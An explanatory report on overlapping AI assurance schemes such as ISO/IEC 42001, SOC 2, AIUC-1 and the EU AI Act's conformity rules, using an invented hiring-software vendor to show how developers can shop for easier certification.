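# Overlapping AI assurance schemes and the risk of certification shopping

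## What is an AI assurance scheme, and what can a developer choose?

AI assurance means checking claims about an AI system, or about the company that develops it, against stated criteria and reporting the result to people who rely on it. These are usually customers, regulators or investors who cannot examine the system themselves. For instance, an employer buying software to rank job applicants rarely sees the model or its training data, so it has to decide how far to believe the vendor. *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), a study by CDEI, the UK government's advisers on data ethics, traces assurance from its origins in accounting to its later spread into cybersecurity and quality management.

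An assurance scheme is a set of criteria and rules on who may assess against them, how the assessment is done, and what mark or report results. Standards bodies, governments, professional associations and private consortia now run many schemes for AI, and a developer can often choose among them. If some schemes are easier to meet than others, the developer has a reason to choose the easiest.

### From a written standard to an international agreement

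An AI assurance scheme starts with a standard, a document that sets out requirements. In December 2023, the international standards organisations ISO and IEC published one for AI, ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation should manage the AI it develops or uses. A standard alone does not specify who checks compliance, how much evidence they must see or how often they must repeat the check.

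The field's official glossary, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), defines a scheme as rules and procedures that describe what is being assessed, identify the requirements and provide the method. PJLA's *Conformity Assessment Schemes* (2026), a briefing from an American accreditation body, calls a scheme "the complete operational framework" and treats the standard as only one part of it. Two schemes can therefore use the same standard but differ considerably in how thorough their assessments are.

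A scheme owner is the body that writes and controls a scheme. Almost anyone can own one. The glossary mentions government authorities, trade associations, groups of assessors and single assessors. When a single assessor owns the scheme, the same firm sets the requirements and sells assessments against them. ISO and IEC are rewriting their guide for scheme owners, ISO/IEC 17067, which currently covers product certification. The draft, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2025), extends the guide to every kind of scheme and adds a section on scheme integrity. The European catalogue lists publication for March 2027.

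An assessor is any organisation that carries out the check, whether a certification body, an audit firm or a testing laboratory. It gathers and reviews evidence, decides whether the requirements are met and, if so, issues a statement saying they are. Many schemes then require surveillance, meaning repeat checks while the statement remains valid. Assessors have their own standards to meet. ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets requirements for certifying management systems competently, consistently and impartially, and ISO/IEC 17065 does the same for products, processes and services. In July 2025, ISO/IEC (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems.

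Accreditation is formal confirmation by a higher body that an assessor is competent and impartial. UKAS accredits assessors in the United Kingdom and DAkkS does so in Germany, both under a further standard, ISO/IEC 17011. Carnahan and Phelps (2018) explain in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer for the US standards agency NIST, that accreditation bodies declare their own compliance with ISO/IEC 17011, and that staff from similar bodies may then evaluate them. This peer evaluation is the final check at the international level.

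Those peers accept each other's work under a multilateral recognition arrangement. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI) has run it since 1 January 2026, replacing the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) and the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC). Members of both endorsed a single organisation in 2019 and formally approved it in October 2024, according to ILAC's *A short History of the Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*. Global ACI is registered as a society in New Zealand. Its members include six regional groups, one of which, European Accreditation, undergoes peer evaluation every four years. European Accreditation puts Global ACI's worldwide total at 126 full members. The changeover is still under way. Global ACI (2026) announced DAkkS as a member only in September. NATA's *Specifying the Use of Global Accreditation Cooperation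 Incorporated Accreditation* (2026), a Global ACI letter distributed by Australia's accreditation body, gives 1 January 2029 or later as the expected end date for the old IAF and ILAC marks.

AI is a recent addition to a large certification system. Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025* (2026) counted more than 3.28 million valid management-system certificates from accredited certifiers at the end of 2025, about half of them for ISO 9001, the general quality standard. The survey covered ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management-system standard, for the first time.

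### What each kind of check can show

How much a buyer can learn from an assurance statement depends on who made it and what they examined. Larkfield, an invented company in Leeds, sells employers one tool that ranks CVs and another that scores recorded video interviews.

Larkfield could declare that its tools meet a standard. This is self-declaration, even if Larkfield hires a consultant to do the checking under its control. ISO/IEC 17050 covers the form of such a claim and the documents that should support it. Carnahan and Phelps associate declarations with cases where a failure would do little harm, or where authorities can punish false claims and pull products from the market. An employer who reads a declaration knows who is answerable for it but has no independent evidence that it is true.

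Testing measures a characteristic by a set procedure. A laboratory might run 10,000 past applications through the CV ranker and compare how often men and women reach the shortlist. This gives more direct evidence of how the tool behaves than any other option. But the evidence covers only the version, data and measure used in the test, and a new release or applicants from another industry may produce different numbers. Someone also has to decide whether a gap of, say, four percentage points is acceptable.

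Management-system certification assesses the company. Within a stated scope, auditors compare Larkfield's policies and procedures with a standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 and check that staff follow them. The certificate can show that Larkfield has a working process for finding and handling bias, but not that the interview scorer is unbiased, because a company can follow its process and still decide to sell a tool with a known weakness.

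Product certification assesses the tool itself. A certifier evaluates the evidence, decides whether to issue a certificate, and may test again later. This is probably what most employers imagine when they hear that an AI product is "certified". Carnahan and Phelps describe such programmes as designed mainly for mass-produced goods, where the certifier wants to know that each new unit will match the last. Software that changes every few weeks fits that model badly unless the scheme specifies which changes void the certificate.

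Attestation reports follow the accountants' model, for which CDEI lists five elements: three parties, an agreed subject matter, suitable criteria, sufficient evidence and a conclusion. The parties are the one responsible for the subject matter (Larkfield), the practitioner who examines it and the user who relies on the result. An employer might receive a written opinion on the claim that Larkfield tested every release in 2026 for differences in selection rates. Such a report can contain detail that a certificate omits, though a narrow claim or lenient criteria will make a reassuring conclusion easier to reach. The name is confusing because ISO and IEC use "attestation" for any statement that requirements are met, including certificates and self-declarations.

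All five are harder to do well for AI than for a product such as a kettle. CDEI notes that nobody can formally guarantee that an AI system's outputs are fair, because fairness cannot be measured with certainty. *Mind the Gap*, a paper on the Stanford University website, considers some assurance methods usable for narrow applications and for organisational processes, but describes those for systems built on large language models as being in their infancy. In September 2025, the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* said it was still unclear what standards AI systems, and the firms that assess them, should have to meet.

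### Larkfield's four choices

Suppose a supermarket chain tells Larkfield that it will buy only from vendors with "independent AI certification", but does not specify which certification. Suppose also that Larkfield's own tests show that the interview scorer gives lower marks to applicants with foreign accents.

The company first has to pick a standard. A product-level fairness test would probably expose the accent problem. A management-system auditor might find that Larkfield had recorded the problem, put someone in charge of it and set a date for a fix, and could reasonably pass the company on that basis. Either route would satisfy the supermarket's wording. Real vendors in neighbouring markets take the management-system route. Isle of Man Today's *Isle of Man firm secures ISO certification for AI governance* (2026) reported that the Dynascale group, which sells AI and workforce-management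 software, had gained certificates for ISO/IEC 42001 and for information security after one combined audit.

Larkfield then chooses an assessor. The UK government counted more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market in 2024, only a minority of them independent third parties, and judged the quality of what they sell to be unclear. Larkfield might get three quotes that differ in price, days on site and whether any of the auditors understands machine learning. Accreditation narrows the range if the buyer checks what it covers. In a letter that NATA distributed, Global ACI recommends that buyers use their purchasing documents to ask for accreditation "for the relevant standard and scope". Without those words, a certifier accredited only for information security could display an accreditation mark in its marketing while selling AI certificates that its accreditation doesn't cover.

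Scope is the third decision, and the easiest for a buyer to overlook. Larkfield can put both tools in scope or only the CV ranker, and either way it can truthfully announce an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate on its website. Limited scopes are normal. When AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced its certificate in November 2024, it named the four AI services covered. A reader who knows the list can check whether it includes the service they use. A limited scope becomes a problem when it leaves out the source of the risk. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot, where a buyer can't learn anything about the heating element from a standard for the electrical safety of the cord.

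Finally, Larkfield can choose which country's accreditation body oversees its certifier. It could hire a certifier accredited by UKAS, DAkkS or another member of the recognition arrangement. Other signatories accept certificates issued under UKAS accreditation as technically equivalent, a principle UKAS advertises as "Accredited once, accepted everywhere". This saves exporters a second audit. But if one country's accreditation body supervises its certifiers lightly, their certificates still count as equal to everyone else's until the peer evaluators notice.

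### Legitimate choice and certification shopping

A developer can have good reasons for any of these decisions. One scheme may fit hiring software better than another, an assessor may do the same work for less money, and German customers may want a certificate they recognise. Certification shopping is the narrower practice of choosing a scheme, assessor or scope because it is easier to pass, often while keeping worse results private. One test is whether the developer would make the same choice if every option were equally hard to pass. Larkfield would still leave out the interview scorer if its reason were that it plans to retire the tool in spring, but not if its reason were the accent results. Price makes the distinction harder to draw, because an audit may cost less when the auditor spends two days on it instead of six.

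Outsiders cannot see a developer's motives, and the paperwork contains little evidence of them. An assessment can end in failure, but under ISO/IEC definitions an attestation exists only when the requirements are met. Certifiers publish lists of the organisations that passed. A client may also ask for its own certificate to be suspended or withdrawn, so a name's disappearance from a list does not necessarily mean a failed audit. Outsiders are left with circumstantial evidence, such as a change of assessor soon after a critical report or a scope that omits the riskiest product.

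A clean audit can reflect either a well-run company or an undemanding auditor, and the result alone does not show which. Dynascale's auditors raised no non-conformities, according to Isle of Man Today, and AWS reported a surveillance audit in November 2025 with no findings. There is no sign of certification shopping in either case.

### Race to the bottom, convergence and fragmentation

One vendor's choice of scheme has little effect, but many such choices may change the schemes themselves, because assessors and scheme owners need clients. Any change in stringency, meaning how hard a scheme is to pass for a system that should fail, is what matters most to track. The overall failure rate is a poor measure of stringency, since a scheme can reject good systems over paperwork, or pass nearly everyone because only well-prepared companies apply.

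In a race to the bottom, schemes or assessors become less strict over time because they are competing for clients. The evidence would be that defective systems pass more often than they used to, and that this change follows the loss of clients to less strict rivals. If no such loss came first, the change might have another cause, such as AI systems outgrowing old tests.

Convergence means that rival schemes come to require the same things, whether their requirements become stricter or looser. A system that fails one scheme then becomes more likely to fail the others for the same reasons. Under fragmentation, the schemes stay different, so developers collect several certificates for one product, and buyers cannot compare them or substitute one for another. Mutual recognition is an agreement to accept another scheme's or assessor's result as equivalent to one's own. It is weak evidence of convergence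 because the parties can agree to treat unequal results as equal. A race to the bottom can leave every scheme at the same low standard, or it can continue in a fragmented market where buyers cannot tell which certificates have become weak.

Any of these changes can be made to the written rules, to the way assessors apply them, or to both. According to Carnahan and Phelps, the value of a result depends on the adequacy of the standard and on the competence, consistency and impartiality of the assessor. A simple model shows why the rules and their application must be measured separately. Let *r* be the share of defective systems that the written rules would reject if assessors applied them in full, and *a* the share of those systems that assessors do reject. Ignoring rejections on other grounds, stringency is *r* × *a*. The figures below are invented.

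| Scheme and year | Written rules (*r*) | Application (*a*) | Stringency (*r* × *a*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, year 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| B, year 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| A, year 5 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| B, year 5 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

In practice, A has become half as hard to pass and B has also become easier, but someone who compared only the documents would report that B had risen to A's level. If competition for clients caused this, it is a race to the bottom, even though the written rules improved.

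Researchers can estimate *r* by reading the rules and comparing what each set would require of the same flawed system. To estimate *a*, they need cases where the answer is known. They could send one flawed tool to several assessors, or count how many certified tools later prove defective. Both methods require people to agree first on what counts as a defect. In hiring they often don't, because the same tool can pass one reasonable measure of fairness and fail another.

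## Which AI assurance schemes exist, and how far do they overlap?

When Larkfield's supermarket asked for "independent AI certification", it could have meant any of several schemes. Some certify the company, and others test a particular system. A few well-known frameworks lead to no official certificate, though vendors still cite them in sales documents. If a buyer would accept either of two overlapping schemes, the developer can choose between them. If the buyer wants both, the second may find problems the first misses.

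### Checks on how a company is run

A company that wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has to write an AI policy, assess its risks, consider how its systems could affect people, and review the results regularly. An annex to the standard lists 38 controls on matters such as data quality and suppliers. The company can leave out a control if it gives its reasons in a document called a statement of applicability. Two certified companies may therefore have different controls in place, and a customer who sees only the certificates cannot tell which controls each company uses.

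The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body for cloud security, describes a two-stage audit in its guide *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*. Auditors review the management system's documents and design in stage 1, then check whether it works in practice in stage 2. The certificate lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year. Auditors can read the company's test results, but the standard doesn't require them to run their own tests.

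ISO/IEC 42006, a newer standard for the firms that certify to ISO/IEC 42001, is meant to make their audits more consistent. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, says the work requires technical AI knowledge, auditing, ethics, law and familiarity with the client's industry. It adds that the standard gives the UK a basis for accrediting these firms. The rules for auditors are firmer than they were before July 2025, but the requirements on AI developers have not changed. ISO/IEC 42006 costs 159 Swiss francs to buy.

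It is too early to judge how large the AI assurance market will become. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), an infographic of the official figures, lists 96,709 certificates for ISO/IEC 27001, the information-security standard, but has no entry for ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management system standard.

EN 18286 is also a management standard, but it has a narrower purpose. European standards committees wrote it for companies that provide "high-risk" AI systems under the EU's AI Act, a category that includes most software for selecting job applicants. Under ISO/IEC 42001, a company weighs risks largely against its own objectives, whereas EN 18286 ties the same kind of procedures to the Act's aims of protecting people's health, safety and fundamental rights. EN 18286 also covers monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents. The two standards differ in legal effect as well, so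 a company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can't assume that it meets EN 18286.

SOC 2 is older than both and was not designed for AI. It is an attestation report on a company's controls over its information systems. Only licensed accountants may issue one, using criteria from the AICPA, their American professional body. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the client can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and "processing integrity", meaning that a system processes data completely and accurately. In a Type 1 report, the accountant assesses the design of the client's controls on a given date, and in a Type 2 report, whether the controls worked over a period of months.

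A SOC 2 report could show the supermarket that Larkfield restricts access to applicants' data and removes former employees' accounts promptly. It would probably not cover whether the interview scorer marks down foreign accents. The criteria may change soon. Umesh (2026) reported in October, in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, that the AICPA had opened a consultation on revising them. The consultation closes on 15 January 2027, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026).

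### AIUC-1 and the testing of agents

AIUC-1 covers AI agents, meaning systems that take actions such as sending messages, issuing refunds or changing records. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, launched it in 2025. Schellman, the first firm to audit against the standard, notes that AIUC also sells insurance.

The July 2026 version has 51 active requirements. AIUC attached them to its *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The requirements range from written policies on customer data to safeguards against agents making unauthorised payments. Six concern third-party testing for resistance to attack, harmful outputs, replies outside the agent's remit, risks that the customer defines, invented facts, and misuse of the software tools the agent can operate.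 These tests must take place at least every three months.

External auditors check the client's controls, while AIUC runs the technical tests, then reviews the material and issues the certificate. Sensiba, an accounting firm that audits against AIUC-1, says that the auditor has to review production code, configuration and logs, and that the agent is tested with thousands of adversarial prompts. According to a consultant's listing on the AWS marketplace, the controls audit is annual. The whole process takes about four to eight weeks, according to the Cloud Security Alliance.

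This is much more direct evidence about a product than a management-system audit provides. An agent may behave differently after a model update, and a quarterly test is more likely to catch the change than a yearly review of procedures. But AIUC writes the requirements, accredits the auditors, runs the tests and decides who gets the certificate, roles that other schemes keep separate. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, AIUC also helps clients close gaps before testing begins. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, by contrast, a certifier may not consult on the management systems it certifies. How much this matters depends largely on whether AIUC only explains why a client failed a requirement or also designs the fix that it then tests.

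An insurer that pays for the failures of certified agents has a reason to test them properly, but it also earns premiums from each new client, which could give it a reason to test less strictly.

AIUC-1 also accredits its own auditors rather than relying on an outside body such as UKAS. Sensiba (2026) announced its full accreditation on 4 November, after earlier holding a provisional one. BSI, the British standards and certification group, audits AIUC-1's operational controls and holds three accreditations for ISO/IEC 42001, so a developer could ask the same firm for either certificate.

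A client can also leave out parts of AIUC-1. AIUC's submission describes the requirements to flag high-risk outputs for human review, let users intervene in real time, and have a quality-management system as optional. In May 2026, the marketplace listing showed 65 mandatory and 65 optional controls. There are good reasons to make some controls optional. For example, a requirement for secure code makes no sense for an agent that never writes code. Still, two AIUC-1 certificates may rest on rather different sets of checks.

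The list of requirements changes often. In early 2026 AIUC retired a requirement to share transparency reports and merged it into one on documenting a transparency policy, which is now optional. A buyer comparing two certificates should therefore check which version each company met. The change doesn't prove that the scheme became easier to pass, because outsiders can't see whether it altered any certification decision.

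On 19 October 2026 the accountants' body AICPA and AIUC announced a joint certification. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that they call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. The claim to be first comes from the organisations selling the certification. *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) describes it as a combination of the two existing schemes. Combining them makes sense, because SOC 2 covers the company's general controls and AIUC-1 covers the agent. However, the AICPA opened a consultation on new SOC 2 criteria ten days after the announcement, so the SOC 2 half of the certification may soon use different rules.

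### Other ways to examine a system

IEEE CertifAIEd comes from the standards arm of IEEE, the engineers' professional association. IEEE-authorised assessors examine a particular system against criteria for transparency, accountability, privacy and algorithmic bias. They rely largely on documents about how the developer built and uses the system, but the evidence can include test results. Larkfield could have its interview scorer assessed against the bias criteria, which makes CertifAIEd a better match for the accent problem than SOC 2. AIUC-1 would not fit because it is for agents, and the scorer only produces a number.

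Singapore's media and technology regulator launched AI Verify in 2022. The scheme combines a checklist of processes with free software for testing a model's fairness, robustness and explainability. Developers can do the assessment themselves and show customers the resulting report. The report doesn't give a pass or fail, and Singapore doesn't guarantee that a system tested with AI Verify is free from bias.

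Singapore also has a sandbox in which developers work with specialist testers. In one project, the testers copied the profiles of invented job candidates, changed attributes such as race, gender or language, and checked whether a job-matching system gave different results. A similar test of Larkfield's scorer would use the same interview answers spoken in several accents. If the scores differed, the accent would be the likely reason.

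France's national testing laboratory, LNE, offers a certificate for the processes a company uses to design, develop, evaluate and maintain AI. LNE wrote the requirements with help from industry and also carries out the audits, so it is both scheme owner and assessor. The certificate is similar in subject to ISO/IEC 42001 but concentrates more on engineering work than on company policy.

The Cloud Security Alliance built its scheme, STAR for AI, partly from other organizations' schemes. At level 1, a company fills in a questionnaire based on the Alliance's list of AI controls and publishes the answers in an online registry. Level 2 adds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and an automated score for the questionnaire. The registry also lists AIUC-1, so it may contain companies' own answers alongside the results of outside audits and tests. A buyer has to look at a listing's level to know whether anyone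 outside the company checked the claims.

The Cloud Security Alliance's guidance for auditors is more demanding than the level 1 questionnaire. *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* tells auditors to look for records of attack testing by independent specialists and for an independent audit at least every 12 months. The auditor checks that someone competent tested the system, but may not repeat the test.

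### Frameworks without an official certificate

The US standards agency NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework divides AI risk management into four functions, called govern, map, measure and manage, and suggests activities under each. Its use is voluntary, and NIST certifies neither companies nor assessors. A consultant can still sell Larkfield an assessment against the framework, but the conclusion would be the consultant's, not NIST's. A vendor that describes itself as "NIST AI RMF certified" is therefore referring to a certificate issued by someone other than NIST.

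ETSI EN 304 223 is a European standard for the security of AI models and systems. It grew out of a UK government code of practice and has 13 principles that run from design to retirement. Under one of them, developers have to test for security before release and should use independent testers. ETSI wrote the standard but, like NIST, does not certify anyone. Other organisations can build a scheme on it, and how strict that scheme is would depend on the evidence its owner demands.

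| Scheme or framework | Subject of the check | Main evidence | Tests of the system itself | Who assesses, and how often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Company's AI management | Policies, records, staff interviews | Auditor need not run any | Certification body; three-year certificate, yearly surveillance |
| EN 18286 | Quality management for high-risk AI | Procedures and records, including test records | Provider runs them | Provider itself or an assessor authorised by an EU state, depending on the legal route |
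| SOC 2 | Controls over information systems | Descriptions of controls, samples of records | None specific to AI | Licensed accountants; usually yearly |
| AIUC-1 | A named agent and the controls around it | Policies, code, logs, test results | Yes, at least quarterly | Auditors accredited by the scheme, yearly; AIUC runs the tests |
| STAR for AI | Company's AI controls | Questionnaire; ISO/IEC 42001 certificate at level 2 | Not required at level 1 | Company itself at level 1; certification body at level 2 |
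| IEEE CertifAIEd | A particular system | Documents matched to ethics criteria | Results can form part of the evidence | Assessors authorised by IEEE |
| AI Verify | A particular system and its processes | Checklist and software tests | Yes | Developer, or a tester it hires; no fixed interval |
| LNE certificate | Processes for building and maintaining AI | Procedures and project records | Auditor examines how the company tests | LNE |
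| NIST AI RMF | Whatever the user selects | No fixed set | Suggested to the user | No official assessor |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Security of a model or system | Depends on the scheme built on it | Developer tests before release | No assessor appointed by ETSI |

Costs are much harder to compare than requirements. Anyone can read the NIST and ETSI documents or use the AI Verify software for free, but assessors generally quote each client separately, and the price depends on the company's size and the scope it chooses. Staff time adds to the cost, probably by a lot for a company that has never written down its procedures.

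### One requirement under three standards

Suppose Larkfield builds an agent that questions applicants by chat and books interviews for those who score well enough. The agent could come under ISO/IEC 42001, EN 18286 and AIUC-1. In 2,000 practice conversations it gives 12 harmful replies, a rate of 0.6 per cent. In one, it tells an applicant who uses a wheelchair not to bother applying.

ISO/IEC 42001 requires Larkfield to define how it will verify the agent and to set criteria for using the results. If Larkfield's written criteria allow it to release any agent with a rate below 1 per cent, this one qualifies. The auditor can ask how the company chose that number and whether it considered the effect on applicants, but the standard sets no maximum rate. It also doesn't specify how often Larkfield must repeat the test, so a yearly test could satisfy the auditor if Larkfield's plan calls for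 one.

EN 18286 supports the AI Act's quality management requirements, which include procedures for testing before, during and after development, and a stated frequency for the tests. The Act also requires providers to test high-risk systems against measures and thresholds set in advance and suited to the system's purpose. Larkfield still does the testing and proposes the threshold. But it would struggle to defend a threshold that treats the reply to the wheelchair user as a minor slip in tone, because discrimination is among the harms the Act is meant to prevent. If the problem appears after sale, Larkfield's monitoring procedures have to detect it.

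AIUC-1 splits this into several requirements. Larkfield has to list the kinds of harm its agent could cause, test for them before release and install safeguards such as filters. Requirement C010 calls for outside experts to test for harmful outputs, including bias and high-risk advice, at least every three months. They should record their scope and results, and Larkfield should track the fixes. AIUC's example of a benchmark the testers might use is ToxiGen, a collection of toxic and harmless statements about minority groups.

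The 12 bad replies would therefore reach someone outside Larkfield every quarter, which neither of the other standards guarantees. However, C010 and its published controls don't set a failure rate at which an agent must lose its certificate, so AIUC has to judge whether 0.6 per cent is tolerable and whether Larkfield's repairs are good enough.

The three texts don't determine whether this agent should pass, because each leaves the threshold to someone's judgement. For the same reason, a reader can't work out *r*, the earlier model's term for the share of defective systems the written rules would reject. AIUC-1 at least produces test results that could be compared across clients if AIUC published them.

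### Substitutes and complements

Most of these schemes complement each other in content. A management-system audit covers how Larkfield makes decisions, SOC 2 covers its general controls, and AIUC-1 covers what the agent does under test. Fieldguide, which sells software to audit firms, holds all three. CPA Practice Advisor's *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (2026) presents the new certificate as building on the company's existing ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and SOC 2 Type 2 report. AIUC also drew on ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework in writing AIUC-1, so some of the paperwork can be reused.

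The firms that sell the assessments also describe them as complements. Sensiba says ISO/IEC 42001 governs how an organisation manages AI but does not measure whether a particular agent's safeguards work. Schellman says leading AI companies are adopting both. Both firms have an interest in selling a client two audits, but Sensiba's distinction matches what the standards contain.

The supermarket's wording is loose enough that Larkfield could submit an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for the company, an AIUC-1 certificate for the chat agent or an IEEE certificate for the interview scorer, even though the three schemes assess different things. If the request named the interview scorer and the risk of unequal scores, Larkfield would lose most of its freedom to choose.

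Some schemes are also close substitutes in content. The LNE certificate and ISO/IEC 42001 cover similar topics, and a French company might reasonably choose between them based on where its customers are. AI Verify and IEEE CertifAIEd can both address bias in a particular system, but the developer's own report under AI Verify gives a buyer less assurance than an outside assessor's decision under CertifAIEd.

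If companies that gain AIUC-1 certificates let their ISO/IEC 42001 certificates lapse, the two would be substitutes in practice, whatever the assessors say. Fieldguide kept both, but one company is weak evidence. *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reported in November that BlackLine, an accounting-software company, had become the first "agentic financial operations platform" to earn the certificate. Being first in such a specific category may win customers, whether or not the certificate replaces another one.

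Schemes also overlap in the evidence they use. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* allows auditors to examine SOC 2 or ISO/IEC 42001 reports when they assess a company that makes AI models, so the company doesn't have to prove the same thing twice. But if the accountant who wrote the SOC 2 report missed something, the next auditor may miss it too, and a buyer who counts two independent checks has only one. AIUC warns in its submission that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can create "correlated false confidence".

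AIUC also cautions that a provider's certificate does not show that a customer has configured and controlled the system properly. Suppose the supermarket connects Larkfield's agent to its personnel database. The agent can now reach information it couldn't reach during the tests, and neither a certificate for Larkfield's company nor one for its standard product covers this setup. Holding more certificates doesn't solve the problem unless one of them covers the system as the supermarket uses it.

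### Eighteen initiatives and little coordination

More organisations work on AI security than issue certificates. In August 2026 Zenity mapped 18 initiatives, at least six of which had started since April. Seven of the 18 worked on the security of AI agents, and Zenity found no visible coordination between most of them. It expects incompatible standards unless this changes. Zenity selected and classified the initiatives itself, and it has an interest in the subject because it sells security products for agents.

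The seven include the Cloud Security Alliance, NIST's work on agent standards, the software-security group OWASP, and TC260, the Chinese committee for cybersecurity standards. Zenity thinks the six outside China could converge, because several already share corporate supporters. Google and Microsoft each appear in ten of the 18 initiatives and Anthropic in eight. Shared membership makes it easier for one group to learn what another is drafting, but it doesn't guarantee agreement, since a company can send different staff to each group. TC260 lacks such links because Chinese companies and research institutes write its standards through state channels.

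The figure of 18 overstates how many certificates a company could choose from, and the map is better evidence of duplicated drafting. Many of the initiatives share information about attacks, release tools or write guidance, and none of those would give Larkfield a certificate to show a customer. Zenity counts only two or three that deal with certification and compliance, and describes most of what exists as voluntary and self-reported. However, the seven agent-security efforts do not include AIUC-1, which is one of the few that leads to a certificate.

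That could change quickly. A guidance document can become the basis of a scheme once an assessor starts charging for checks against it, as consultants already do with the NIST framework. If the seven groups settle on different rules for, say, how an agent should identify itself, a developer may have to build and document the same feature in several ways, and may also look for customers with the least demanding requirements.

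Creative work has many labels of its own, which certify that a person and not an AI made the work. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, lets authors use a "Human Authored" mark based on their own declaration, and permits minor help such as spell-checking. The rival "Not By AI" badge allows up to a tenth of the content to come from AI. A novelist who used a chatbot to draft one chapter in twenty could fail to qualify for the first label but still display the second, and few readers would know how the two differ.

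## Where does the law reward a certificate, and who picks the assessor?

A buyer who learns that a certificate is easy to get can stop accepting it. A regulator may be unable to do so once a law attaches a benefit to the certificate, because every recognised way of earning it then counts the same. Applicants who are marked down for their accents by Larkfield's interview scorer have even less say, since they had no part in choosing how the scorer was checked and probably never heard of the check.

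Some invented figures show how a legal benefit changes Larkfield's incentives. Suppose a strict assessor would pass the faulty scorer with a probability of 0.3 and a lenient one with a probability of 0.8, and a certificate is worth £50,000 in extra sales. Ignoring fees, the lenient assessor is worth £40,000 to Larkfield on average and the strict one £15,000. If buyers find out and stop valuing the lenient assessor's certificates, the £40,000 falls to zero and Larkfield does better with the strict firm. Now suppose that either certificate also brings a legal benefit worth £200,000. Even after buyers stop valuing the lenient assessor's certificates, that assessor is worth £160,000 (0.8 × £200,000), against £75,000 for the strict one (0.3 × £250,000), so Larkfield still does better with the lenient firm.

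How much certification shopping a law allows depends on which of Larkfield's four choices it leaves open: the standard, the assessor, the scope, and the country whose authorities oversee the assessor.

### Standards with legal force in the EU

Under Article 2, the EU's AI Act applies to companies that place AI systems on the EU market, wherever they are based. The article appears in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. If Larkfield sold its tools to employers in Germany, it would be a "provider" under the Act, and both tools would count as high-risk.

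High-risk systems must meet requirements on risk management, data, documentation, logging, instructions for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Many of these requirements are broad. For example, training data must be "sufficiently representative", so Larkfield has to work out how many applicants with foreign accents to include.

Under Article 40, if a system follows a harmonised standard, authorities must presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers. An authority can still rebut this "presumption of conformity" with evidence, but the provider doesn't have to start by proving that the system meets each of those requirements.

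A standard becomes harmonised after the European Commission asks the European standards bodies to write it, they draft and adopt it, and the Commission publishes its reference in the *Official Journal*, the EU's gazette. The presumption begins only with that publication, so EN 18286, the European standard on quality management for high-risk AI, doesn't provide it just because a company can buy a copy. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act, still cited the late arrival of standards as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules. A provider that wants to rely on EN 18286 first has to find its reference in the *Official Journal* and check whether the Commission attached any restrictions.

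EN 18286 also raises a drafting problem. For high-risk systems, Article 40(1) ties the presumption to the section of the Act that sets requirements for the system itself, but the duty to run a quality management system is in the next section. The 2026 amendments direct the Commission to request standards that support a presumption for both sections, so lawmakers evidently expect quality-management standards to support one, but they did not change the wording of Article 40(1).

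ISO/IEC 42001 gives no presumption of conformity, because ISO and IEC wrote it for worldwide use and not in response to a Commission request under the Act. An accredited certificate may help Larkfield show that it keeps good records, but the authority can decide how much weight to give it.

Even for a harmonised standard, the benefit comes from following it, and Article 40 doesn't require a certificate. Larkfield could hire a certifier to check its procedures against EN 18286 or check them itself. Cybersecurity is an exception, because under Article 42 a system with a certificate from certain EU cybersecurity schemes is presumed to meet the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. The 2026 amendments added that a high-risk system meeting the conditions of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act also counts as meeting those requirements.

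### Who carries out the assessment

Article 43 determines who must check a high-risk system before it goes on sale. A notified body is an assessor that a member state has authorised to check products against EU law.

| System | Who assesses it | Who picks the assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit scoring and the other listed uses apart from biometrics | The provider | Nobody; no outside assessor takes part |
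| Biometric system that fully follows harmonised standards or common specifications | The provider or a notified body | The provider |
| Any other biometric system | A notified body | The provider |
| Biometric system for police, migration or asylum authorities or EU institutions, if it needs outside assessment | A public supervisory authority | The law |
| Biometric system under the EU AI Office's supervision, if it needs outside assessment | A notified body acting for the Commission | The Commission |
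| AI in a product such as a medical device or lift | Whoever the product law requires | Usually the manufacturer, if an outside body is needed |

Larkfield's tools belong in the first row. The company checks that its quality management system meets the Act, compares its technical documentation with the requirements, and confirms that its development process and its plan for monitoring after sale match the documentation. It then signs a declaration, registers the system in an EU database and adds the CE mark, which also appears on toys and toasters. No outsider has to review the interview scorer first, so an employer would be wrong to take the mark for an independent verdict.

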